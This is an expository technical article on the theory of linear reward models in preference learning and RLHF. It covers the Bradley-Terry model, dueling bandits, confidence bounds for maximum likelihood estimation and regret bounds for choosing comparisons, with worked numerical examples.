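# Linear reward models in the theory of preference learning: what the assumption buys and how far the guarantees extend

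## What is a linear reward model, and what do the theorems promise?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people value from their choices between alternatives. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses from a language model, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Theorists represent people's judgement of how good a response is by a number, the reward, which the learner never sees. When theorists use a linear reward model, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner can compute beforehand, so the learner only has to find the weights.

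With this assumption, theorists can prove an upper bound on how far the learner's choices fall short of the best ones after a given number of comparisons. In practice, reward models are deep neural networks whose features change during training, and it is not obvious that these bounds carry over to them.

### One prompt, two responses, one label

The basic setting is the contextual dueling bandit. "Bandit" is slang for a slot machine, and a gambler facing several machines learns only about the one they play. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two at once and learns only which did better. In each round of a contextual dueling bandit, the learner receives a context $x$, shows a person two options $a$ and $b$, and records which one the person prefers. For a language model, the context is a prompt and the options are two responses. Comparisons are attractive because scores on an absolute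 scale are noisy, expensive to collect and poorly calibrated from one person to the next, as *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) points out.

A rule must connect the hidden reward $r$ to the visible label. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The link function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the better one wins. With the logistic curve, equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) also describes a Gaussian model, in which each option's quality varies between comparisons along a bell curve and the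 option with the higher draw wins. Both links are S-shaped and flatten at the ends, so large reward differences of quite different sizes produce nearly the same labels.

Only differences enter the formula, and this limits what any amount of data can reveal. Take a reward $r$ and add to it a number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$\big[r(x,a)+c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,b)+c(x)\big] = r(x,a)-r(x,b),$$

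so the old and new rewards give every possible label the same probability. Comparisons therefore identify a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. If people also compared responses to different prompts, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that their analysis could accommodate, a single overall constant would remain.

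The missing constant doesn't affect which response to a prompt is best, so developers fix it by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, shifted the reward model so that responses written by labelers scored zero on average. But the constant matters when a task requires an absolute level of quality. Deb and colleagues require the learner to stay nearly as good as a trusted baseline, and they show that a safety test borrowed from bandits with numerical rewards can then fail, with losses that grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

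### Features and weights

A feature map $\phi$ is a function that turns a prompt and response into a vector of $d$ numbers. The linear reward model sets

$$r(x,a) = \langle w, \phi(x,a)\rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\phi_i(x,a),$$

where the learner knows $\phi$ and does not know the weight vector $w$. Suppose, for illustration, that $\phi$ counts factual errors and hundreds of words, and that a reader's weights are $-1$ and $-0.2$. A 300-word answer with no errors earns $-0.6$, and a 100-word answer with one error earns $-1.2$. The difference is 0.6, so the longer, accurate answer wins about 65% of the time.

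A linear reward model is linear in its weights. Its features may come from any computation, however complicated, as long as the learner fixes that computation before looking at the comparisons.

Putting the linear reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\langle w, \phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)\rangle\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between two feature vectors as the input and the label as the output. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) uses this correspondence to treat each duel as a single action in a generalised linear bandit, a better-understood problem whose estimation results it then applies. One comparison gives information about every other response with related features, and the learner has to estimate $d$ numbers whether there are ten possible responses or infinitely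 many.

In a linear model, comparisons identify only those directions of the weight vector that change some reward difference, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in their statistical survey of RLHF. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, takes the same value for both responses and cancels, so its weight can't be learned. Zhu and colleagues address this by requiring the weights to sum to zero. This removes the ambiguity when every option has its own on-off feature, because adding $c$ to every weight then adds $c$ to every reward and leaves the differences unchanged. With other feature maps, the undetermined directions can be different.

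### From single responses to trajectories

Some tasks take many steps. A robot, for example, takes an action in each of a series of states, and a person compares two complete runs, or trajectories. In Pacchiano, Saha and Lee's *Dueling RL* (2021), the learner picks two policies (rules for choosing actions), runs each for $H$ steps, and receives one bit indicating which trajectory the person preferred. The feature map now applies to a whole trajectory $\tau$, whose score is $\langle w, \phi(\tau)\rangle$.

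If $\phi(\tau)$ is a sum of features of the individual steps, the score is a sum of per-step rewards, as in standard reinforcement learning. Pacchiano and colleagues also allow features that are not such sums, such as whether a robot visited both of two rooms. The best action can then depend on everything that happened earlier, so there are far more policies to consider.

When there is only one step and no change of state, the trajectory problem reduces to the bandit problem. A language model's response can be modeled either way, as a sequence of words or as one large action. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used the second approach. The model receives a prompt and responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends.

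### Regret and suboptimality

Theorems about this setting offer two kinds of guarantee, depending on who picks the comparisons.

When the learner picks them, the guarantee concerns regret, the total loss over all rounds from not having shown the best option. If $a_t^\star$ is the best response in round $t$, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two that the learner showed, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r(x_t,a_t^\star) - \tfrac12\big(r(x_t,a_t)+r(x_t,b_t)\big)\Big].$$

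A round adds no loss only if both responses are as good as the best one. Comparing the best response with itself would meet this condition, but the outcome would be a fair coin flip, and the learner would gain no information from it. Learning therefore requires some loss, and the theorems bound the total. A typical bound grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, it limits total loss to 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the bound on average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

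Older work on dueling bandits measures regret by how far the best option's probability of beating the chosen ones exceeds one half. Saha and Gopalan show that for small, bounded scores this measure agrees with regret measured in reward, up to constant factors. For large rewards the two can differ by much more, because the excess probability is at most one half but the reward gap can grow without limit.

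When somebody else has already collected the comparisons, the guarantee concerns suboptimality. The learner receives $n$ labelled pairs and returns a policy $\hat\pi$, and the theorem bounds

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[r(x,\pi^\star(x)) - r(x,\hat\pi(x))\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi^\star$ is the best policy. The reward in this formula is the true one. A policy that scores superbly on the learned reward model can still have a large gap. Poor comparisons cost the learner nothing here, but it cannot ask for the comparisons that are missing, so these theorems need a condition on how well the data cover the responses that matter. Under such a condition, Zhu and colleagues obtain a gap of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving the gap takes about four times as many comparisons.

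The InstructGPT pipeline looks more like the fixed-data problem. Labelers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the team then trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train a policy.

### Realizability

Both kinds of theorem assume realizability, meaning that the true reward belongs to the set of functions the learner searches. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption for an arbitrary set of bounded functions and treats the linear case as an example. In the linear case, realizability means that a single weight vector of limited length reproduces the true reward exactly for every prompt and response, including those nobody has compared.

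This is a strong condition. If the reader in the earlier illustration also cares about tone, and no combination of the features captures tone, then no weight vector is correct. More comparisons bring the learner closer to the best available weights, but they can't remove the error that comes from the features.

The Bradley-Terry model is a separate assumption, and it can also fail. It requires a single reward behind all the labels, which rules out cycles in which $a$ usually beats $b$, $b$ usually beats $c$, and $c$ usually beats $a$. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) note in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that real preference data can contain such cycles. Disagreement between people is a similar problem. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their disagreement is noise. If the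 two responses in every pair differed in reward by the same amount, a difference of about 1.6 would produce that agreement rate. But labelers with firm, differing tastes could produce the same rate, and a single reward would then not describe any of them.

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) avoids part of this problem by assuming that the preference probabilities themselves are realizable. It does not assume an underlying reward, only that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

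### The last-layer reading

The case for applying linear theory to language models rests on how engineers build reward models. A language model converts text into a long vector, its hidden state, and a final layer uses that vector to predict the next word. To build a reward model, engineers replace the final layer with a weight vector, which multiplies the hidden state to give a single score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this kind of small linear head the most common design. The hidden state serves as $\phi(x,a)$, and $d$ is its length, which is 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues.

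Zhu and colleagues adopt this reading. They assume a known, fixed $\phi$ and remark that in a language model it usually comes from removing the last layer of the pre-trained network. They add in a footnote that InstructGPT's features could be trained further during reward learning, but that they hold the features fixed to simplify the analysis. The InstructGPT team removed the final layer of a model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations and trained the rest to output a score. Liu and colleagues describe end-to-end training, which uses the comparisons to adjust the whole network, as the modern practice.

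For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the linear theory covers fitting 4,096 weights on top of a frozen network, while end-to-end training adjusts about seven billion. After end-to-end training, the score is still an inner product between a weight vector and a hidden state. But the proofs rely on a feature map that the learner knows in advance, and the hidden state doesn't meet that condition because training on the comparisons has changed it too.

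### From separate arms to function classes

The first theory of dueling bandits, introduced by Yue and colleagues in 2009, used no features. The learner had $K$ options, or arms, related only by a consistent ranking. The regret bound grows in proportion to $K$, which is acceptable for the paper's main example, a search company choosing among a few ranking algorithms. It is useless for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100. Much of the research over the following decade weakened the conditions on the ranking. Busa-Fekete and colleagues survey the results, including algorithms that require only that one arm beats all the others.

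Assuming linear rewards removed the regret bound's dependence on the number of arms. Saha and Gopalan proved regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ for sets of arms that may be infinite, and Pacchiano and colleagues applied the linear score to trajectories, though still with a finite set of states. Chen and colleagues then replaced the linear form with general function classes, which are any sets of candidate functions whose complexity can be measured in the way the theorem requires. Their result includes linear models as a special case. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues returned to linear rewards, but for data already collected, in a setting modeled on InstructGPT.

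Work on general classes has continued with *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), which gives a bound under the Bradley-Terry model that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bound applies to an objective that penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Zhang and colleagues call linearity in a known feature map "potentially restrictive" and do not assume it.

Researchers still use the linear model. In January 2026, Li, Yi and colleagues aimed to analyse RLHF in a way closer to practice in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, but kept what they call the "standard linear reward assumption". They dropped the comparisons instead and assumed that the learner can observe true rewards. In October 2026, Deb and colleagues developed one algorithm for linear rewards and another for general reward classes, but the second still requires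 the true reward to belong to the class.

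## Why does linearity make comparisons easy to learn from?

If the reward is linear, a learner can estimate its weights from a list of wins and losses, with an explicit bound on the error. This bound has a short proof, and much of the theory builds on it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which studies policies that exploit flaws in a reward model, calls the bound a "standard tool" of recent RLHF theory.

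### The likelihood of a set of comparisons

Suppose the learner has $n$ comparisons. In comparison $i$, a person saw responses $a_i$ and $b_i$ to the prompt $x_i$. Let $y_i = 1$ if the person preferred $a_i$ and $y_i = 0$ otherwise, and let

$$z_i = \phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i)$$

be the feature difference. For any candidate weight vector $w$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the label $y_i=1$ the probability $\sigma(\langle w,z_i\rangle)$. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed labels gives the likelihood of $w$. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and dividing by $n$ gives a loss:

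$$\ell(w) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_i\log\sigma(\langle w,z_i\rangle) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\langle w,z_i\rangle)\big)\Big].$$

The maximum likelihood estimator $\hat w$ is the weight vector that minimises this loss among all vectors of length at most $B$. Engineers train neural reward models on the same loss, with the network's reward difference in place of $\langle w,z_i\rangle$.

The gradient of the loss is

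$$\nabla\ell(w) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\sigma(\langle w,z_i\rangle)\big)\,z_i.$$

Each comparison moves the weights along its own feature difference, in proportion to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. If the current weights give $a_i$ a 73% chance of winning, the gap is 0.27 when $a_i$ wins and 0.73 when it loses, and a loss moves the weights in the opposite direction.

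Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\nabla^2\ell(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(\langle w,z_i\rangle)\,z_iz_i^\top, \qquad \sigma'(u)=\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big).$$

Along any direction $v$, the curvature of the loss is $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma'(\langle w,z_i\rangle)\langle v,z_i\rangle^2$, which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, so every local minimum is global and ordinary gradient descent can find it. The labels don't appear in the formula, so at a given $w$ the curvature depends on which pairs people compared, not on which responses they preferred.

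### A floor under the curvature

A convex loss can still be nearly flat, and then we can't locate its minimum precisely. The next step is to show that the loss curves by at least a certain amount.

If every feature vector has length at most $L$ and every candidate weight vector has length at most $B$, then all reward differences lie between $-2LB$ and $2LB$. The logistic curve has slope $1/4$ at zero and flattens in both directions. The curvature constant is its smallest slope over the possible reward differences:

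$$\gamma = \min_{|u|\le 2LB}\sigma'(u) = \frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

(Zhu and colleagues print $LB$ in the statement of their lemma, but their proof uses $2LB$, since two vectors of length $L$ can be $2L$ apart.) Replacing every slope in the Hessian by $\gamma$ gives

$$\nabla^2\ell(w)\succeq\gamma\,\Sigma, \qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the left side has at least as much curvature as the right in every direction. The feature-difference matrix $\Sigma$ is a $d\times d$ table, and it contains everything the proof needs to know about which pairs people compared. The number $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average squared amount by which the compared pairs differed along $v$.

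The argument depends on the bound $B$ because labels barely distinguish one large reward difference from another. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case error of even the best estimator grows without limit if the scores can be arbitrarily large.

The constant $\gamma$ shrinks quickly as the possible reward differences grow. In later work on bandits, *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) confines the harm from a small $\gamma$ to a lower-order term of the regret. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) describes further improvements that rely on how gradually the slope of the link function changes.

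### Noise in the labels

Let $w^\star$ be the true weight vector. With unlimited data the loss would be flat at $w^\star$. With finite data, chance tilts it, and the gradient at $w^\star$ measures the tilt. Write $\varepsilon_i = y_i-\sigma(\langle w^\star,z_i\rangle)$ for the difference between a label and its true probability. Then

$$\nabla\ell(w^\star) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i z_i.$$

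Each $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero, so the terms partly cancel. Saha and Gopalan note that $\varepsilon_i$ is $\tfrac12$-sub-Gaussian, which roughly means its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\tfrac12$.

The proof measures the gradient $g$ by the length $\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}$, assuming for now that $\Sigma$ has an inverse. This length gives less weight to directions in which the compared pairs differ a lot, where noise also accumulates fastest. Its square equals $1/n$ times the squared length of the projection of the noise vector $(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n)$ onto a $d$-dimensional space. The rest of the noise has no effect on the gradient, so the bound depends on the number of features $d$ and not on the number of possible responses.

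The squared length of the projection averages at most $d/4$. To bound the chance of a much larger value, Zhu and colleagues use an inequality that Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, proved with explicit constants. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\nabla\ell(w^\star)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2 \le \frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)}{4n}.$$

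This step assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels. If the learner picks each pair based on earlier labels, the step requires a different inequality. Saha and Gopalan's version for that case has an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Combining the two bounds

Let $\Delta=\hat w-w^\star$ be the error of the estimate, and let $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta}$. Expanding the loss around $w^\star$ and applying the floor on the curvature gives

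$$\ell(\hat w)\ \ge\ \ell(w^\star)+\langle\nabla\ell(w^\star),\Delta\rangle+\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2.$$

But $\hat w$ minimises the loss, so $\ell(\hat w)\le\ell(w^\star)$. Both statements can hold only if the tilt outweighs the curvature:

$$\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\ \le\ -\langle\nabla\ell(w^\star),\Delta\rangle\ \le\ \|\nabla\ell(w^\star)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma,$$

where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Dividing by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ and inserting the bound on the gradient gives

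$$\|\hat w-w^\star\|_\Sigma\ \le\ \frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This is the invertible case of Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues, with the constants written out. Their general statement is that, for any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat w-w^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2},$$

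where $C$ is a universal constant. (Their proof leaves out the factor $\tfrac12$ from the expansion, which affects only $C$.) Adding $\lambda I$ acts like a little artificial data in every direction, so that the matrix has an inverse even if nobody compared some directions. The cost is the term $\lambda B^2$. Choosing $\lambda$ of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2B^2n)$ keeps that cost as small as the first term. When $\Sigma$ has an inverse, $\lambda=0$ works and $C=\sqrt3$ is large enough.

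A comparison yields only one bit, but the learner has the same guarantee as if it saw each reward difference as a number with noise of standard deviation $1/\gamma$. For ordinary least squares with noise of standard deviation $s$, Hsu and colleagues bound the squared error by $s^2\big(d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)\big)/n$, and the bound for comparisons is identical with $s=1/\gamma$. This noise can be large, but the error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Shah and colleagues similarly found that, for scoring individual items, comparisons and numerical scores lead to the same rates up to constant factors, so the choice between them depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is.

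The lemma also covers richer data, such as comparisons of trajectories whose features are summed over their steps. When labelers rank $K$ responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, engineers can split the ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and Zhu and colleagues show that the bound keeps its form. But splitting wastes some information. In their simulations with three features, fitting whole rankings gave smaller errors than fitting the pairs, and the advantage was greater for rankings of nine than of four.

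### Reading the ellipsoid

The weight vectors that satisfy the bound form an ellipsoid around $\hat w$, narrow in directions with plenty of data and long in directions with little. For a new pair of responses with feature difference $v$, the estimated reward difference is $\langle\hat w,v\rangle$, and its error satisfies

$$|\langle\hat w-w^\star,v\rangle|\ \le\ \|\hat w-w^\star\|_\Sigma\cdot\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

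The lemma bounds the first factor, which is the same for every pair. The second factor depends on the direction of $v$, and the learner can compute it from $\Sigma$ alone. With a general function class, the learner would have to find the largest and smallest reward difference among all functions that fit the data.

Take the reader from the earlier illustration, whose features were factual errors and hundreds of words. Suppose the reader has made 100 comparisons. In 90 of them the two answers had the same length and one contained an extra error. In the other 10 the answers had equally many errors and one was 100 words longer. Then

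$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}=\sqrt{\frac{v_1^2}{0.9}+\frac{v_2^2}{0.1}}.$$

The multiplier is 1.05 for a pair that differs by one error and 3.16 for a pair that differs by 100 words. The uncertainty about length is three times the uncertainty about errors because length has one-ninth as many comparisons. For a pair that differs by both one error and 100 words, the multiplier is 3.33, nearly all of it due to length. Thirty more comparisons of length would halve the uncertainty about length, whereas the same number of comparisons of errors would leave it unchanged.

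The factor of three is exact for the bound but only approximate for the estimate itself. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of a single comparison, a standard measure of how much it reveals about the weights, as

$$\sigma(\langle w,z\rangle)\big(1-\sigma(\langle w,z\rangle)\big)\,zz^\top.$$

A comparison whose outcome is nearly certain therefore contributes little. With the reader's true weights of $-1$ and $-0.2$, an extra error makes the outcome more predictable than an extra 100 words does, so each comparison of errors is slightly less informative. The approximate standard errors are 0.24 and 0.64, a ratio of 2.7. The lemma does not account for this variation because it replaces every slope with the smallest one.

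That replacement also makes the bound loose. Suppose the learner knows that neither weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, which gives $\gamma=0.197$. After 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence bound on the error is 1.9 for the first weight and 5.8 for the second. An estimate and a true weight that both lie between $-1$ and $1$ can't differ by more than 2, so these bounds rule out almost nothing. With 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the bounds fall to 0.19 and 0.58.

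For a single direction fixed in advance, the uncertainty need not grow with the number of features $d$. *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017) proves a bound without the factor $\sqrt d$, but the bound requires a lot of data in every direction. Even with the curvature constant at its maximum of $1/4$, two features and $\delta=0.05$, it requires over 14,000 comparisons along each axis, and this number grows with $d^2$.

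Some directions may have no data. Suppose a third feature records whether the answer cites a source, and no compared pair differed on it. The third row and column of $\Sigma$ are then zero. Every value of the third weight gives the labels the same likelihood, so only the limit $B$ on the length of the weight vector restricts that weight. Adding more comparisons that differ only in errors and length would not change this.

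The same thing happens when the learner estimates a reward level instead of a difference. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them reveals only the second weight, because the first feature cancels. The uncertainty about the first response's reward can become arbitrarily large as $\lambda$ shrinks, while the multiplier for the difference between the two stays at most 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure each response against a reference vector, and suggest the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb.

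### One feature for every response

Without shared features, each response needs its own score. Shah and colleagues studied this case, which is a linear model with one on-off feature per response. Each $z_i$ then contains one $1$, one $-1$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\Sigma$ describes a network that links each pair of compared responses. A direction without data corresponds to a break in the network, where nobody compared any response from one group with any response from another. The labels then can't determine how the groups rank against each other.

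For a connected network and enough data, the maximum likelihood estimator has an expected squared error of order $d/n$, measured by $\Sigma$, where $d$ is the number of items. No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A thousand answers to one prompt therefore require estimating a thousand scores, and those scores don't help with the next prompt.

Measuring error by $\Sigma$ hides the effect of the comparison network's shape, because it gives little weight to poorly measured directions. If error is measured by ordinary distance instead, then for ten items and a fixed number of comparisons, the upper bound on the squared error is about 20 times larger when people compare only neighbours in a chain than when they compare all pairs equally often.

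### Where the proof breaks for nonlinear rewards

Now let the reward $r_w$ depend on $w$ in a nonlinear way, and write $f_i(w)=r_w(x_i,a_i)-r_w(x_i,b_i)$ for the reward difference in comparison $i$. The bound on the noise survives, with the gradient $\nabla f_i(w^\star)$ in place of $z_i$. The floor on the curvature does not. The Hessian becomes

$$\nabla^2\ell(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sigma'(f_i(w))\,\nabla f_i(w)\nabla f_i(w)^\top-\big(y_i-\sigma(f_i(w))\big)\,\nabla^2f_i(w)\Big].$$

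The second term is zero for a linear reward, because the second derivative of a linear function is zero. For a nonlinear reward, the second term can be positive or negative and can outweigh the first.

If the reward isn't linear in the weights, the loss may not be convex, even for a network with one input and two weights. Let the network's reward be $w_1w_2$ times a single feature, and suppose that a response with one more unit of the feature wins 73% of the time, so that the true product $w_1w_2$ is 1. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both fit perfectly, with an average loss of 0.58. Their midpoint, $(0,0)$, predicts a coin flip and has a loss of 0.69, which would be impossible if the loss were convex, because a convex function can't rise between two of its minima.

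A nonlinear model also loses the other benefits of linearity. The gradient $\nabla f_i$ is $(1,1)$ at the weights $(1,1)$ and $(0.5,2)$ at the weights $(2,0.5)$, although both sets of weights give the same rewards. The matrix that summarises the data therefore depends on the unknown weights, and the formula for uncertainty holds only as a local approximation. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers have not fully studied how accurate such approximations are for deep reward models. The dimension $d$ also becomes the number of trainable parameters.

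Zhu and colleagues worked out what remains of the lemma. Suppose the reward's gradient has length at most $\alpha_1$ and its second derivative has size at most $\alpha_2$. Their bound becomes

$$\|\hat w-w^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\Big(\lambda+\frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma}+\alpha_1\alpha_2B\Big)B^2},$$

with $\Sigma$ now built from the gradients at $w^\star$. Setting $\alpha_2=0$ recovers the linear lemma. Otherwise the terms with $\alpha_2$ remain however large $n$ becomes. This is a weakness of the proof and does not show that maximum likelihood fails, since Zhu and colleagues also prove that the true parameters minimise the loss when data are unlimited. In 2023 they left open how to obtain an error that vanishes.

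Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, obtain one under stronger assumptions. They analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes the reward to be a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its original one. They assume that the loss with unlimited data has a single global minimum, a condition the two-weight network violates unless its duplicate solutions are ruled out. They also assume that the compared pairs cover every direction that comparisons can identify. The policy's shortfall, measured by reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and they prove a lower bound of the same order.

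The upper bound applies only when the number of comparisons, $n$, exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. For a model with seven billion trainable parameters, a threshold of even one comparison per thousand parameters would mean seven million comparisons.

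## What can be proved when the learner chooses the comparisons?

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can focus them on whatever it knows least about, but every poor response it shows adds to its loss. If rewards are linear, it can keep its total loss over $T$ rounds from growing faster than about $d\sqrt T$, however many responses there are.

*Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) studies a learner that sees a set of options in each round, shows some of them, and observes only which one wins. When the learner shows two at a time, the problem is called the contextual dueling bandit. Saha's algorithm MaxInP ("maximum informative pair") has a short proof.

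### One round of the algorithm

Before round $t$ the learner has made $t-1$ comparisons with feature differences $z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}$. It keeps a running total,

$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top,$$

which is the feature-difference matrix from before, without the division by $n$. The uncertainty about a pair of responses is

$$u_t(a,b)=\|\phi(x_t,a)-\phi(x_t,b)\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

The learner begins by fitting the weights. It maximises the likelihood of all past labels, minus a small penalty on the length of the weight vector, and obtains $\hat w_t$. Saha's original version has no penalty and starts with a period of random comparisons. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, introduced the penalty so that the learner could skip this period. With $\lambda=4L^2$ and probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated reward difference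 in every round is within $\beta\,u_t(a,b)$ of the true one, where

$$\beta=\frac1{2\gamma}\sqrt{d\log(1+T/d)+2\log(1/\delta)}+2LB.$$

This is the confidence ellipsoid again, with an extra logarithm because earlier labels now influence which pairs the learner compares.

Next, the learner discards responses that can no longer be the best. It keeps $a$ only if, for every other response $b$,

$$\langle\hat w_t,\phi(x_t,a)-\phi(x_t,b)\rangle+\beta\,u_t(a,b)\ge0.$$

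The best response always passes this test, because its true advantage over any rival is at least zero and the estimate is wrong by at most $\beta u_t$.

Finally, the learner shows the two remaining responses with the largest $u_t(a,b)$. For the reader who has made 90 comparisons of errors and 10 of length, the uncertainty, ignoring $\lambda$, is 0.11 for an extra error and 0.32 for an extra 100 words, so the learner would show two answers that differ in length rather than in errors. Once the data rule out answers with extra errors, the learner stops showing them, even if its estimate of how much the reader minds errors is still rough.

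### From uncertainty to regret

Let $u_t$ be the uncertainty of the pair that the learner shows. The response $a_t$ passed the test against the best response $a_t^\star$, so its estimated shortfall is at most $\beta u_t(a_t^\star,a_t)$. The true shortfall can exceed the estimate by at most the same amount. Therefore

$$r(x_t,a_t^\star)-r(x_t,a_t)\le2\beta\,u_t(a_t^\star,a_t)\le2\beta\,u_t.$$

The second inequality holds because $a_t^\star$ and $a_t$ both passed the test, and the learner showed the most uncertain pair among those that did. The same argument applies to $b_t$, so the regret in round $t$ is at most $2\beta u_t$, and a round with large regret must also be informative.

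It remains to add up the uncertainties. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $\sum_t u_t\le\sqrt{T\sum_t u_t^2}$. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of squares by tracking the determinant of $V_t$, which grows as the confidence ellipsoid loses volume. Each comparison multiplies it by a known factor:

$$\det V_{t+1}=(1+u_t^2)\det V_t.$$

Because $\lambda=4L^2$, no $u_t$ exceeds 1, and for such values $u_t^2\le2\log(1+u_t^2)$. Adding over all rounds gives

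$$\sum_{t=1}^Tu_t^2\le2\log\frac{\det V_{T+1}}{\det V_1}\le2d\log(1+T/d).$$

The last step holds because the $d$ eigenvalues of $V_{T+1}$ add up to at most $4L^2(d+T)$, and their product, the determinant, is largest when they are equal. With 50 features and a million rounds, the sum of squares is at most 990, so the uncertainty can exceed one half in fewer than 4,000 of them.

Putting the pieces together,

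$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le2\beta\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)},$$

which is of order $d\sqrt T/\gamma$, up to logarithms. One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from $\beta$, the error in fitting $d$ weights. The other comes from the lemma, because the learner has $d$ directions to explore.

The lemma requires the same feature map in every round. If $\phi$ changed between rounds, $V_t$ would sum vectors whose entries have different meanings. This is an obstacle for neural dueling bandits, which estimate the reward with a network.

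### A million responses

Suppose there are 50 features, a million possible responses and a million rounds, and no two rewards differ by more than 1. The learner then can't lose more than a million in total.

For $K$ arms without features, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, cite a regret bound of order $K\log T/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the second best. With a million arms and a million rounds, this is about 14 million even when the gap is 1, or 14 per round, so it guarantees nothing. The linear rate $d\sqrt T$ with $d=50$ is 50,000, or 0.05 per round. This rate doesn't depend on the number of arms, so it would be the same for the $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 word pieces.

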